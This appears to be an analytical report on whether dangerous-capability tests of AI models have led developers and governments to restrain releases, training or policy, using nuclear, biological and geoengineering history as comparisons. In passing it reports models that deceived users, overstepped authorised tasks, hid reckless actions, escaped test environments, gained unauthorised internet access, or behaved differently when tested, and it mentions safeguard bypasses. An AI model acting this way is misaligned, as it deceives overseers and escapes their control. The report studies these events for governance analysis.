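The scientists could answer the question only by making a dangerous strain, and the mutations that would help other laboratories watch for such a strain could also help someone make one. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the two teams to leave key details out of their papers. The following month, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which ended up lasting about a year. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after reading revised papers, and journals published both in full. Another group then reported that two of the five mutations were already common in wild H5N1 viruses. Supporters saw this as the kind of warning the research was meant to provide. Critics replied that health agencies rarely had sequences from enough wild viruses to act on it.

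The United States issued new rules for reviewing risky research while the argument continued. In October 2014 it paused funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 and required a special review instead. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to write stricter rules. The office had not issued them when the deadline passed that September. In the same order, Trump asked for a plan to cover research that receives no federal money, which the earlier rules mostly did not cover.

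The ferret experiments clearly prompted the first of these restrictions, as officials and researchers said at the time. The later ones have other plausible causes. The 2014 pause followed a series of accidents with anthrax, flu and forgotten smallpox vials at federal laboratories, and the 2025 order followed years of argument over whether Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory.

All these restrictions applied to the research that measured the danger, because nobody was planning to use an airborne H5N1 virus and there was nothing else to restrain. The nearest equivalent in AI is the British institute's decision to pause its riskiest tests after its agents had acted against real people.

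People have made the same two predictions about solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away, but there is much less history to check them against. Opponents of research say that experiments lead to use, because they create experts and institutions with a stake in the idea and make cutting emissions seem less urgent. Supporters say that research exposes drawbacks, and researchers have used computer models to show that geoengineering could shift rainfall and that temperatures would jump if a large programme suddenly stopped. Harvard scientists planned to release a small amount of material from a balloon to see how the particles behaved. They called off a first test flight in Sweden in 2021 after objections from the Saami Council and others, and abandoned the project in 2024. Ending the project left outsiders with less independent evidence about the drawbacks,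 and it did not end interest in using the technology. A private company, Stardust, has since raised $60 million to develop it.

### What separates the cases

| What people measured | Did it show how to build the thing? | What did it reveal? | Could the people measuring stop the use? | Was a treaty or regulator ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons from uranium, 1939 | Only that it might work | Power | No | No |
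| Carbon's absorption of neutrons, 1940 | Yes, one important part | Power | No, but they could keep quiet | No |
| Fallout in bones and teeth | No | Harm | No, but they could tell voters | Yes, test-ban talks began in 1958 |
| Biological weapons in field trials | Yes | Power | Yes, their government owned the weapons | Partly, Britain had proposed a treaty |
| Airborne spread of H5N1 | Yes | Power to cause harm nobody wanted | They could stop the research | Partly, an advisory board and government funders |

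Developers can learn much more from some AI tests than from others. A score on a held-out test resembles the neutron count, since it shows that something works without showing how. A detailed scaffold, or a large set of hard tasks with answers, is closer to the list of H5N1 mutations. The bare number in the French paper was enough to start government programmes, partly because hardly anybody had known whether a chain reaction was possible. Every serious developer in 2026 already knows that models can break into computer networks, so one more high score should prompt fewer new programmes than the neutron count did, unless it reveals an ability people had thought was years away.

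Knowledge also mattered less when materials or equipment were scarce. German scientists knew about boron and could have worked out the route to plutonium, but they lacked pure coke and a cyclotron. Similarly, someone who reads how testers elicited a dangerous capability still needs a strong enough model and the computers to run it. Freely downloadable models remove much of that obstacle.

The fallout measurements are the most encouraging case for people who favour publishing, but they are also the least like dangerous capability evaluations. The strontium-90 in fallout was of no use to anyone, and parents could imagine it in their own children. Most AI tests measure abilities that a general or a chief executive may want. Developers want models that can do AI research but not models that can design viruses, so tests of automated research are more like the neutron count, and biology tests are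 more like the flu experiments. If fallout is a guide, a careful public count of people harmed by AI-assisted attacks might do more to encourage restraint than another test score from a simulated network.

Even then, the restraint may cover only the harm that people can see. Keeping a powerful hacking model from the public while the company's own engineers use it to build the next one is similar to moving nuclear tests underground, because the public is safer from that model but development continues.

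Like the American government in 1969, AI companies own a dangerous technology and can stop using it. But Nixon hardly needed the biological weapons he gave up, because he kept a large nuclear arsenal. A company that gives up its strongest model may have nothing comparable to fall back on. Outside evaluators are more like the St. Louis tooth collectors, who could not stop nuclear tests and had influence only because they could publish their findings. Evaluators lose that influence when a confidentiality agreement prevents them from publishing.

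When the tooth data reached the Senate, senators already had a treaty to vote on, and negotiators had spent five years arguing over what it should cover. The flu researchers' funders could cut off their money. In 1939 Szilard had no existing institution to use, so he tried to organize restraint by telegram, and the effort failed when one party refused. America's mostly voluntary arrangements for AI fall somewhere between these cases. The weakness of American flu policy is a warning for AI, because that policy worked mostly through federal grants, which the companies building the strongest AI models don't depend on.

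### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that AI developers measure products they already plan to sell. Joliot's group had no reactor when it made its measurement in 1939, and the programme came later. AI companies were spending billions of dollars before anyone published a dangerous capability evaluation, so there is less left for a test result to start. Restraint also means giving up more, because developers would lose revenue, whereas the people who measured strontium-90 did not earn their living from selling bombs.

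Governments might have learned about chain reactions later if Joliot had never counted neutrons. But if nobody tested AI models for dangerous abilities, developers would still learn much of what matters from their own commercial tests, and the public would learn less. The argument for not testing is stronger for abilities that no customer wants, because developers might otherwise have no reason to explore them.

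AI results also go out of date. Uranium releases the same number of neutrons today as it did in 1939, so a proper measurement of that number remains reliable. Six years passed between the 1957 strontium study and the test ban. At the pace METR reported in early 2025, with time horizons doubling every seven months, there would be about ten doublings in six years, an increase of more than a thousandfold. A government that took that long to act on an AI test would be regulating a model that nobody used any more. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, a problem that scientists measuring strontium did not face.

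These five cases can't show how often measuring a hazard leads to restraint. Restraint arguably followed in three of them, but that depends on whether moving bomb tests underground counts as restraint. Two of the five also come from the same small group of physicists, a year apart. Even if the five were independent and randomly chosen, and three showed restraint, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were not randomly chosen, because people remember cases where something dramatic followed, and hardly anyone writes the history of a worrying measurement that everybody ignored.

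## Whether test results have changed what developers release

AI companies publish dated accounts of their tests and releases, so the order of events is easier to check than it was with uranium or fallout. But the companies write most of these accounts themselves, and they want to look careful. The most convincing cases are those in which a company gave up something valuable and had no obvious reason to other than the test results.

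### Claude Opus 4 and the biology tests

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2025 the policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. A model needed the next level of safeguards if it crossed a capability threshold, or if Anthropic could not show that the model was well below one. The threshold for level 3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon.

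Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran an uplift study in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Every participant made critical mistakes. People who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

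The result was therefore below the threshold, but Anthropic tightened its safeguards anyway because 2.53 was too close to rule out the danger. This seems reasonable for such a small study. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points on both averages. With the 63% unchanged, the uplift would have been more than 5 if the internet group's true average had been 12%, and about 1.7 if it had been 38%.

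The upper line had a separate problem, which is that no model could have reached it in this study. The internet group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high, short of the required uplift of 5. Anthropic's alternative line was a gap of 80 points between the groups, but the largest possible gap was 75. The study could therefore only clear a model or leave the question open.

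Results on other tests were mixed. Opus 4 scored 83% on one of two long virology tasks, above the 80% at which Anthropic would count a model as having the ability, and 72% on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. On a set of virology questions with images, the threshold was the experts' average of about 22%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was already above that, and Anthropic had released it under its ordinary safeguards, so crossing the threshold on a single test clearly didn't determine which safeguards a model got.

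Anthropic released Opus 4 with the level 3 safeguards. These include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch conversations and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic says the classifiers need a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes block harmless requests. The company called the step provisional and said it might later remove the safeguards, but in April 2026 it was applying protections at least as strong to a newer model.

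*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to put stricter safeguards on its next most advanced model, whether or not tests showed that it needed them. Opus 4's own results therefore can't have been the original reason for the decision. Anthropic wanted to have the safeguards ready early and start improving them. But it also made this plan partly because Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some of the biology tests, so test results still contributed to the decision.

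It is less clear whether the tests measured the right thing. Ho and Berg (2025) raised this question in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* a few weeks after the release. Anthropic itself called written plans a much weaker proxy for a real attempt, in which people would also need materials, persistence and laboratory skill.

### OpenAI's first "High" classification

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 when it launched ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Under OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but treated it as "High" as a precaution.

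The agent's scores were not dramatically higher than those of earlier OpenAI models. It did no better on 350 private questions about fixing virology experiments, where all the earlier models had already beaten the average human score of 40%. It did better on questions about faulty laboratory protocols but stayed below the median expert's 42%. Its clearest gain was on ten very hard questions that depend on finding obscure papers, of which it answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

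OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and that a model could cross it through several small improvements, none of which looked important on its own. This is a sensible way to read a series of noisy tests, but it means the decision depended on a judgement about the trend. A less cautious company could have reported the same scores and changed nothing.

OpenAI released the agent with monitors that check all its traffic for biological content. It also trained the agent to refuse detailed help with biology that has both harmless and harmful uses. These restrictions made the product worse for some legitimate biologists, and OpenAI began building a less restricted version for vetted users. OpenAI later applied the same safeguards to GPT-5 and gave the same reason.

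There are other explanations for OpenAI's caution. OpenAI had been working on biological safeguards for more than a year, and its main rival, Anthropic, had tightened its own in similar ways two months before. With its safeguards ready, OpenAI probably gave up little by calling its model dangerous.

It was also fairly cheap for both companies to restrict an ability that almost no customer wants. Both still released their models. The tests probably led the companies to introduce the safeguards sooner and make them cover more, but these cases can't show what a company would do if a result threatened its sales.

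### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Hacking ability is harder for a company to give up, since much of it comes from the same understanding of software that customers pay for. Even so, in April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its strongest model generally available, largely because of the model's hacking ability.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, on all ten attempts. Anthropic therefore no longer considered the benchmark informative. On CyberGym, which asks agents to reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83%, compared with 67% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

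The Firefox results were much more striking than the rise from 67% to 83%, which would not have led anyone to withhold a model. Testers gave the models a set of crashes in an older version of the browser and asked them to build working attacks. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it 181 times, according to Anthropic figures quoted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The task was easier than a real attack because the testers had left out some of the browser's defences. Nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still beat the older models when the testers removed those flaws.

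Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. No other leading model had done so. The networks Mythos Preview broke into had weak security and no active defenders. It failed on a network that simulated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a well-configured, up-to-date sandbox.

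The model had also found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and outsiders could partly check this. Willison, an independent software developer, traced one flaw to 27-year-old code in the operating system OpenBSD. OpenBSD's maintainers had published a fix on March 25, about two weeks before Anthropic announced the model.

These discoveries seem to have influenced the release decision more than any benchmark did. Anthropic says it chose a limited release after seeing the model find and exploit unknown flaws by itself. So the case supports the view that measurement leads to restraint, but mostly for tests in which a model tries to break real software.

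### The decision to withhold it

On April 7 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. It offered $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that by early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

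Anthropic's decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", according to a footnote in the system card. The release assessment under that policy covers known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe low in all these areas. It reported the hacking results in a separate chapter.

The best example so far of a test result keeping a model from the public did not involve a threshold, which is awkward for supporters of if-then commitments. Anthropic's managers looked at the evidence and chose to hold the model back, but different managers could have sold it on the same evidence without breaking a promise. The case also does not clearly answer Alfour's complaint that outside evaluations never hold a model back. Anthropic took outside tests into account, but its own staff produced most of the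 results it gave as reasons.

Some people suspected other motives. Anthropic may not have had enough computers to serve the model to everyone. When it released Mythos Preview's successors in June, it priced them at less than half as much, which suggests that Mythos Preview was expensive to run. Even then, Anthropic planned to include the new public model in its subscriptions for only two weeks, and to restore it once there was enough capacity.

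But a shortage of computing power can't explain why Anthropic restricted one version of a model and not the other. In June it released the same underlying model in two forms, at the same price. Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against hacking, went to everyone. Claude Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted, went only to Glasswing partners. Both forms need roughly the same computing power, so Anthropic must have had another reason to restrict Mythos 5, and the obvious one is the risk of hacking. Scarce computing power may still have lengthened the wait for a general release, or made it easier to accept.

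The other suspicion is that Anthropic withheld the model for publicity. Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", but thought the caution was justified in this case. Maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already noticed that security reports made with AI had gone from mostly worthless to often very good. Anthropic surely enjoyed the attention, but it could have had much of it by publishing the same results and selling the model anyway, so publicity alone doesn't explain the lost sales well.

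### Fable 5 and the end of the restriction

The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class, until Fable 5 came out on June 9. Its classifiers pass most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said these handoffs happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, which some customers disliked.

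A week earlier, Anthropic had written that releasing such a model would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. The safeguards may have improved enough in those seven days, or the company may have lowered its standard. The release is partly explained by Anthropic accepting imprecise safeguards, when its earlier statement had asked for ones that were both strong and precise. It said that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely and as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad.

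According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that gets past the safeguards on a whole class of requests, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute, however, had made progress towards one in a short period of testing.

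The government then forced a second restriction when its order led Anthropic to withdraw both models from all customers on June 12. Anthropic disputes the reasons for the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It restored Fable 5 on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked harmless coding requests more often. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

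The cyber tests probably delayed general access to Anthropic's strongest model by up to nine weeks. They also led to a longer-lasting restriction on the model's hacking ability, which took up Anthropic staff time and annoyed some users. This is the clearest effect of a dangerous capability evaluation on a release. The tests only delayed and limited the release, though, and Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone.

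### A model that OpenAI shelved for its behaviour

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in tests of its behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

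Although this seemed a stronger act of restraint than either company's biology safeguards, it is weak evidence of how developers respond to tests of dangerous ability, because a badly behaved agent is also a bad product. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the decision to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Customers don't want an agent that ignores their instructions and then gives a false account of what it did, but they may well want one that is extremely good with software, even if it could also break into networks.

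OpenAI's later release of GPT-6.2 Astra fits this reading, because the company sells the model even though it could break into the British institute's hardest cyber range with its safeguards off. The shelved model therefore shows that a company will act on a bad test result when the fault would also hurt its customers.

Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision but wanted independent oversight of such choices. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not remove the problem. This matters more for tests of behaviour than for tests of hacking, since a model can't easily fake a successful break-in.

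OpenAI's other act of restraint that month followed an incident rather than a test result. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The incident was hard to dismiss because nobody had to argue about whether the model could do this in realistic conditions. It led OpenAI to pause training, which none of the test results described so far had done at either company.

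### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. News reports disagreed about what the company was delaying. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, tied the six-week delay to the model's release. But Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, described a delay to training.

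Amodei's essay seems to describe three separate decisions, which explains some of the confusion. Anthropic put off pretraining by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, which is the decision that *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported. And it delayed the full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

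A test result does seem to have caused the release pause. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. This was a test of safeguards, but it is still close to the case for dangerous capability evaluations, because a model needs a strong classifier only if it can do something dangerous.

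Amodei gave a different reason for the training delay. He said Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, with better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, and that no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay. The company moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects from the teams that make its models more capable. Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

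He called six weeks "very substantial", Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. At the pace METR measured in early 2025, time horizons grow by about 15% in six weeks. Progress has been faster since, so the delay probably sets Anthropic back by more than that, especially with 100 fewer people working on capabilities.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the delay. The company had raised $81 billion in a record stock market debut on November 19. It was also facing growing criticism from people who work on AI safety, after a summer in which models from several companies had escaped their test environments. Amodei was asking for a law that would slow all the leading developers, a request that sounds more sincere from a company that has already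 slowed down. Any of these, or a real wish for better security, could have contributed to the decision. It would be a mistake to count the six-week delay as a response to a dangerous capability evaluation.

### Thresholds that moved

Companies have also changed their policies as their models approached the thresholds. Anthropic's May 2025 summary of its policy described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had already accused the company of changing an earlier promise around the release of Opus 4. One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically kept the promise, since it had never concluded that Opus 4 was past the threshold.

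Anthropic adopted version 3 of the policy in February 2026. The company still has to say whether a model has crossed the listed thresholds, but it no longer labels those thresholds with safety levels. It now puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk, which it publishes in regular reports.

The change had a good technical reason. Mythos Preview got nearly full marks on many of the objectively scored tests, so Anthropic had to rely more on trends and its staff's judgment of the model. But the change also gave the company more discretion just as its models were approaching the thresholds. Staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview the same month as the change, though the timing doesn't prove that one led to the other.

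Two thresholds show how much now depends on how a company interprets its own policy. One concerns models that "significantly help" groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already do this by making people more productive. It said it had meant help closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably rewrite the policy to say so. Anthropic may well be right about what it originally meant, but a threshold does little to restrain a company that can clarify its meaning after a model has arguably crossed it.

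The other threshold is for AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By Anthropic's own index, its models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, depending on where Anthropic split the data. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, partly because the people involved said human researchers had made the key advances without much help from AI. It could not publish the details of those advances, and it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

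Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company said progress speeds up much less than productivity does, because research also needs computing power. It estimated that doubling the rate of progress would require a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold.

The result depends heavily on that estimate. Suppose progress speeds up by a factor of u^e, where u is the gain in productivity and e measures how much progress depends on researchers' output. If a 40-fold gain doubles the rate of progress, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30%. But if e were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double the rate of progress, and the model would be at the threshold. Outsiders have no good way to check which value is closer to the truth.

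Some revisions made the policies stricter. Anthropic replaced an older threshold for automated research with one about opportunities for sabotage, and it thinks several of its past models would already meet the new threshold. After its September incident, OpenAI began to require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

Promises to pause have become more conditional. Anthropic's 2025 summary did not mention competitors, but its 2026 statement made pausing depend on other leading developers verifiably doing the same. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The November delay went further than these statements required, because Anthropic didn't wait for anyone else.

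### What staff could use, and what came next

Customers waited much longer for these models than employees did. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, mainly to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. It had never held back a model for such a review before. Staff got access on February 24, six weeks before the public heard of the model and 15 weeks before Fable 5 came out.

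The review was probably too short. Early versions of the model later took reckless steps to finish difficult tasks and in rare cases seemed to hide what they had done. Meanwhile, Anthropic had come to trust the model with more access and less supervision because it was usually reliable. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of the hacking results, but the engineers building its successors still had access to it.

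This is unlikely to be the only case. Axios reported in November 2026 that developers were using strong unreleased models internally. A company that delays a release may therefore lose some income but keep most of the benefit to its own research, and it loses even less if rivals delay too.

Internal limits were getting stricter by the end of the year. Besides delaying the full use of one model, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Johnson describes the wait as an experiment. It is 14 times as long as the review of Mythos Preview, but if it had applied to that model, Anthropic's researchers would still have had about three months with it before the public got Fable 5.

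The evidence of an effect on training is weakest. No company in these cases delayed a training run because an earlier model had scored too high on a dangerous capability evaluation. OpenAI stopped for 11 days after an incident, and Anthropic waited six weeks for reasons Amodei described only in general terms.

The tests may still have mattered indirectly. Anthropic's delay was partly meant to protect the next model better from theft, which would be much less alarming if nobody knew how well such models can hack. But Anthropic's executives had also spent the summer dealing with models that broke into real systems, and that alone could have convinced them that a stolen model would be dangerous.

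## Whether test results have changed laws and public opinion

Laws in Europe and the United States now require AI developers to test their models for severe risks or to report how they do so. Alarming test results didn't necessarily prompt these laws, since a legislature can require tests before seeing any such results, just as a city can require smoke detectors before it has had a serious fire. Attributing the laws to test results would require some evidence that a measured ability changed what lawmakers did.

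### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains the clearest testing requirement. A company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. By default, this applies to any model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. The Act's recitals, which give lawmakers' reasons for the law, mention hacking and easier access to biological weapons as possible dangers but don't cite any model's test score.

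California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is mostly about disclosure. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The full duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

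Lawmakers left the choice of tests to the companies. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. The bill's supporters had also given up independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

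Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, after state lawmakers had worked on it for months. It similarly requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes bills under discussion in New York and Illinois that would also have required companies to undergo annual outside audits. The European, Californian and New York laws all came before Claude Mythos Preview, so its hacking results cannot have caused them.

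These laws still owe a good deal to the practice of testing. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had done so by December 2025. Every policy in METR's original 2024 study used capability thresholds. California's legislators wrote in their findings that the major developers had already made such policies standard practice, but some reported too inconsistently to protect the public. Testing gave lawmakers something definite to require, and would have done so even if every model had scored far below the thresholds.

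### How results reached California's law

In September 2024 Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have created a state board to oversee the largest models and required safety protocols before training. He objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He then asked a group of academics for a report. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented the report as a framework based on scientific analysis of what the technology could do.

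A paper trail connects companies' test results to SB 53 through a report by Bommasani and colleagues, published as a draft in March 2025 and in final form in June. Even in those three months, they wrote, evidence had grown that models could help novices with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They noted that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4. In one of SB 53's findings, the Legislature cites the report and testimony at its hearings as reflecting the advances in capability that the law aims to address.

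This is good evidence that test results influenced the law's justification, but weaker evidence that they influenced its content. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill. The Legislature had also passed SB 1047 in 2024, when models were less capable, and a much milder law after models improved. If scores had determined how strict the law was, the stricter bill should have come second. Perhaps the results gave Newsom the evidence he had asked for, but the cuts to the bill also made it easier to sign, and either could have been enough to get his signature.

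The committee's staff analysis for a September 11 hearing, which legislators were likely to read, describes an MIT class in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. No students tried the task without chatbots, so the exercise couldn't measure how much the chatbots helped. The analysis also describes Anthropic's blackmail exercise, so that result reached the kind of audience it was meant for. But Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, mentioned no test result in his statement to the committee, and the Senate had already voted for the bill 37 to 0.

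### What officials did about Mythos Preview

Governments reacted to Mythos Preview within days, which makes cause and effect easier to trace. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to the Treasury on April 7, the day Anthropic announced the model, to warn them about it. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event. White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting and its purpose in an interview quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had not yet published its tests, so the American officials were presumably relying on Anthropic's account or private briefings.

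Two British ministers cited test results from the government's AI Security Institute as a reason to act in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders dated April 15 (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model also finished a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that this attack would take a person 20 hours.

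The ministers wrote that models' hacking abilities were doubling every four months, down from every eight. The institute's February estimate had been 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Doubling every four months means an eightfold rise in a year, compared with about sixfold at the February rate. The ministers may have rounded the number or had a newer one. They also left out the institute's caution that its simulated networks were easier targets than real ones, partly because the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

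A week later the communications regulator Ofcom cited the same evaluation in a letter to operators of essential services. Ofcom and the ministers both wanted stronger defences, but the ministers had called Mythos Preview "substantially more capable" at attacks than earlier models, while Ofcom called it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws. In May the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were assessing the risks and planned to brief leading banks and insurers. Kendall said the Mythos test had made other countries interested in the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

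This is the clearest case of a test result prompting a government to act, but the action was defensive. In their letter, the ministers asked businesses to discuss hacking at board level, fix basic weaknesses and sign up for official warnings, but they asked nothing of Anthropic. Better defences may be the most useful response to an ability that rival developers will soon have too, but they do not restrain AI development.

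Mythos Preview did affect AI policy in Washington. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the White House reversed course and backed some safety measures after powerful new models, particularly Mythos Preview, alarmed federal officials. President Trump signed the resulting order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Under the order, agencies must develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they share it with other partners.

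The order mentions no model or score, and it rules out mandatory licensing. The White House had dropped an earlier draft, which asked for 90 days, after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, secured the shorter period and helped keep the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

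CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* suggests that concern about Mythos barely changed the administration's overall approach. That may be slightly too dismissive, since there might have been no order without Mythos. The model's abilities seem to have brought the subject to the president's attention, but lobbying then had more influence on the order's terms.

### Why a similar OpenAI model drew less reaction

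Ten days after the order, the government acted much more forcefully, though no new hacking score prompted it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of June 11, Amazon told officials it had found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models. At least five other companies also called. The next afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That evening they imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using the models.

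Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some software and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. But an official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats, because none surpassed Mythos's level.

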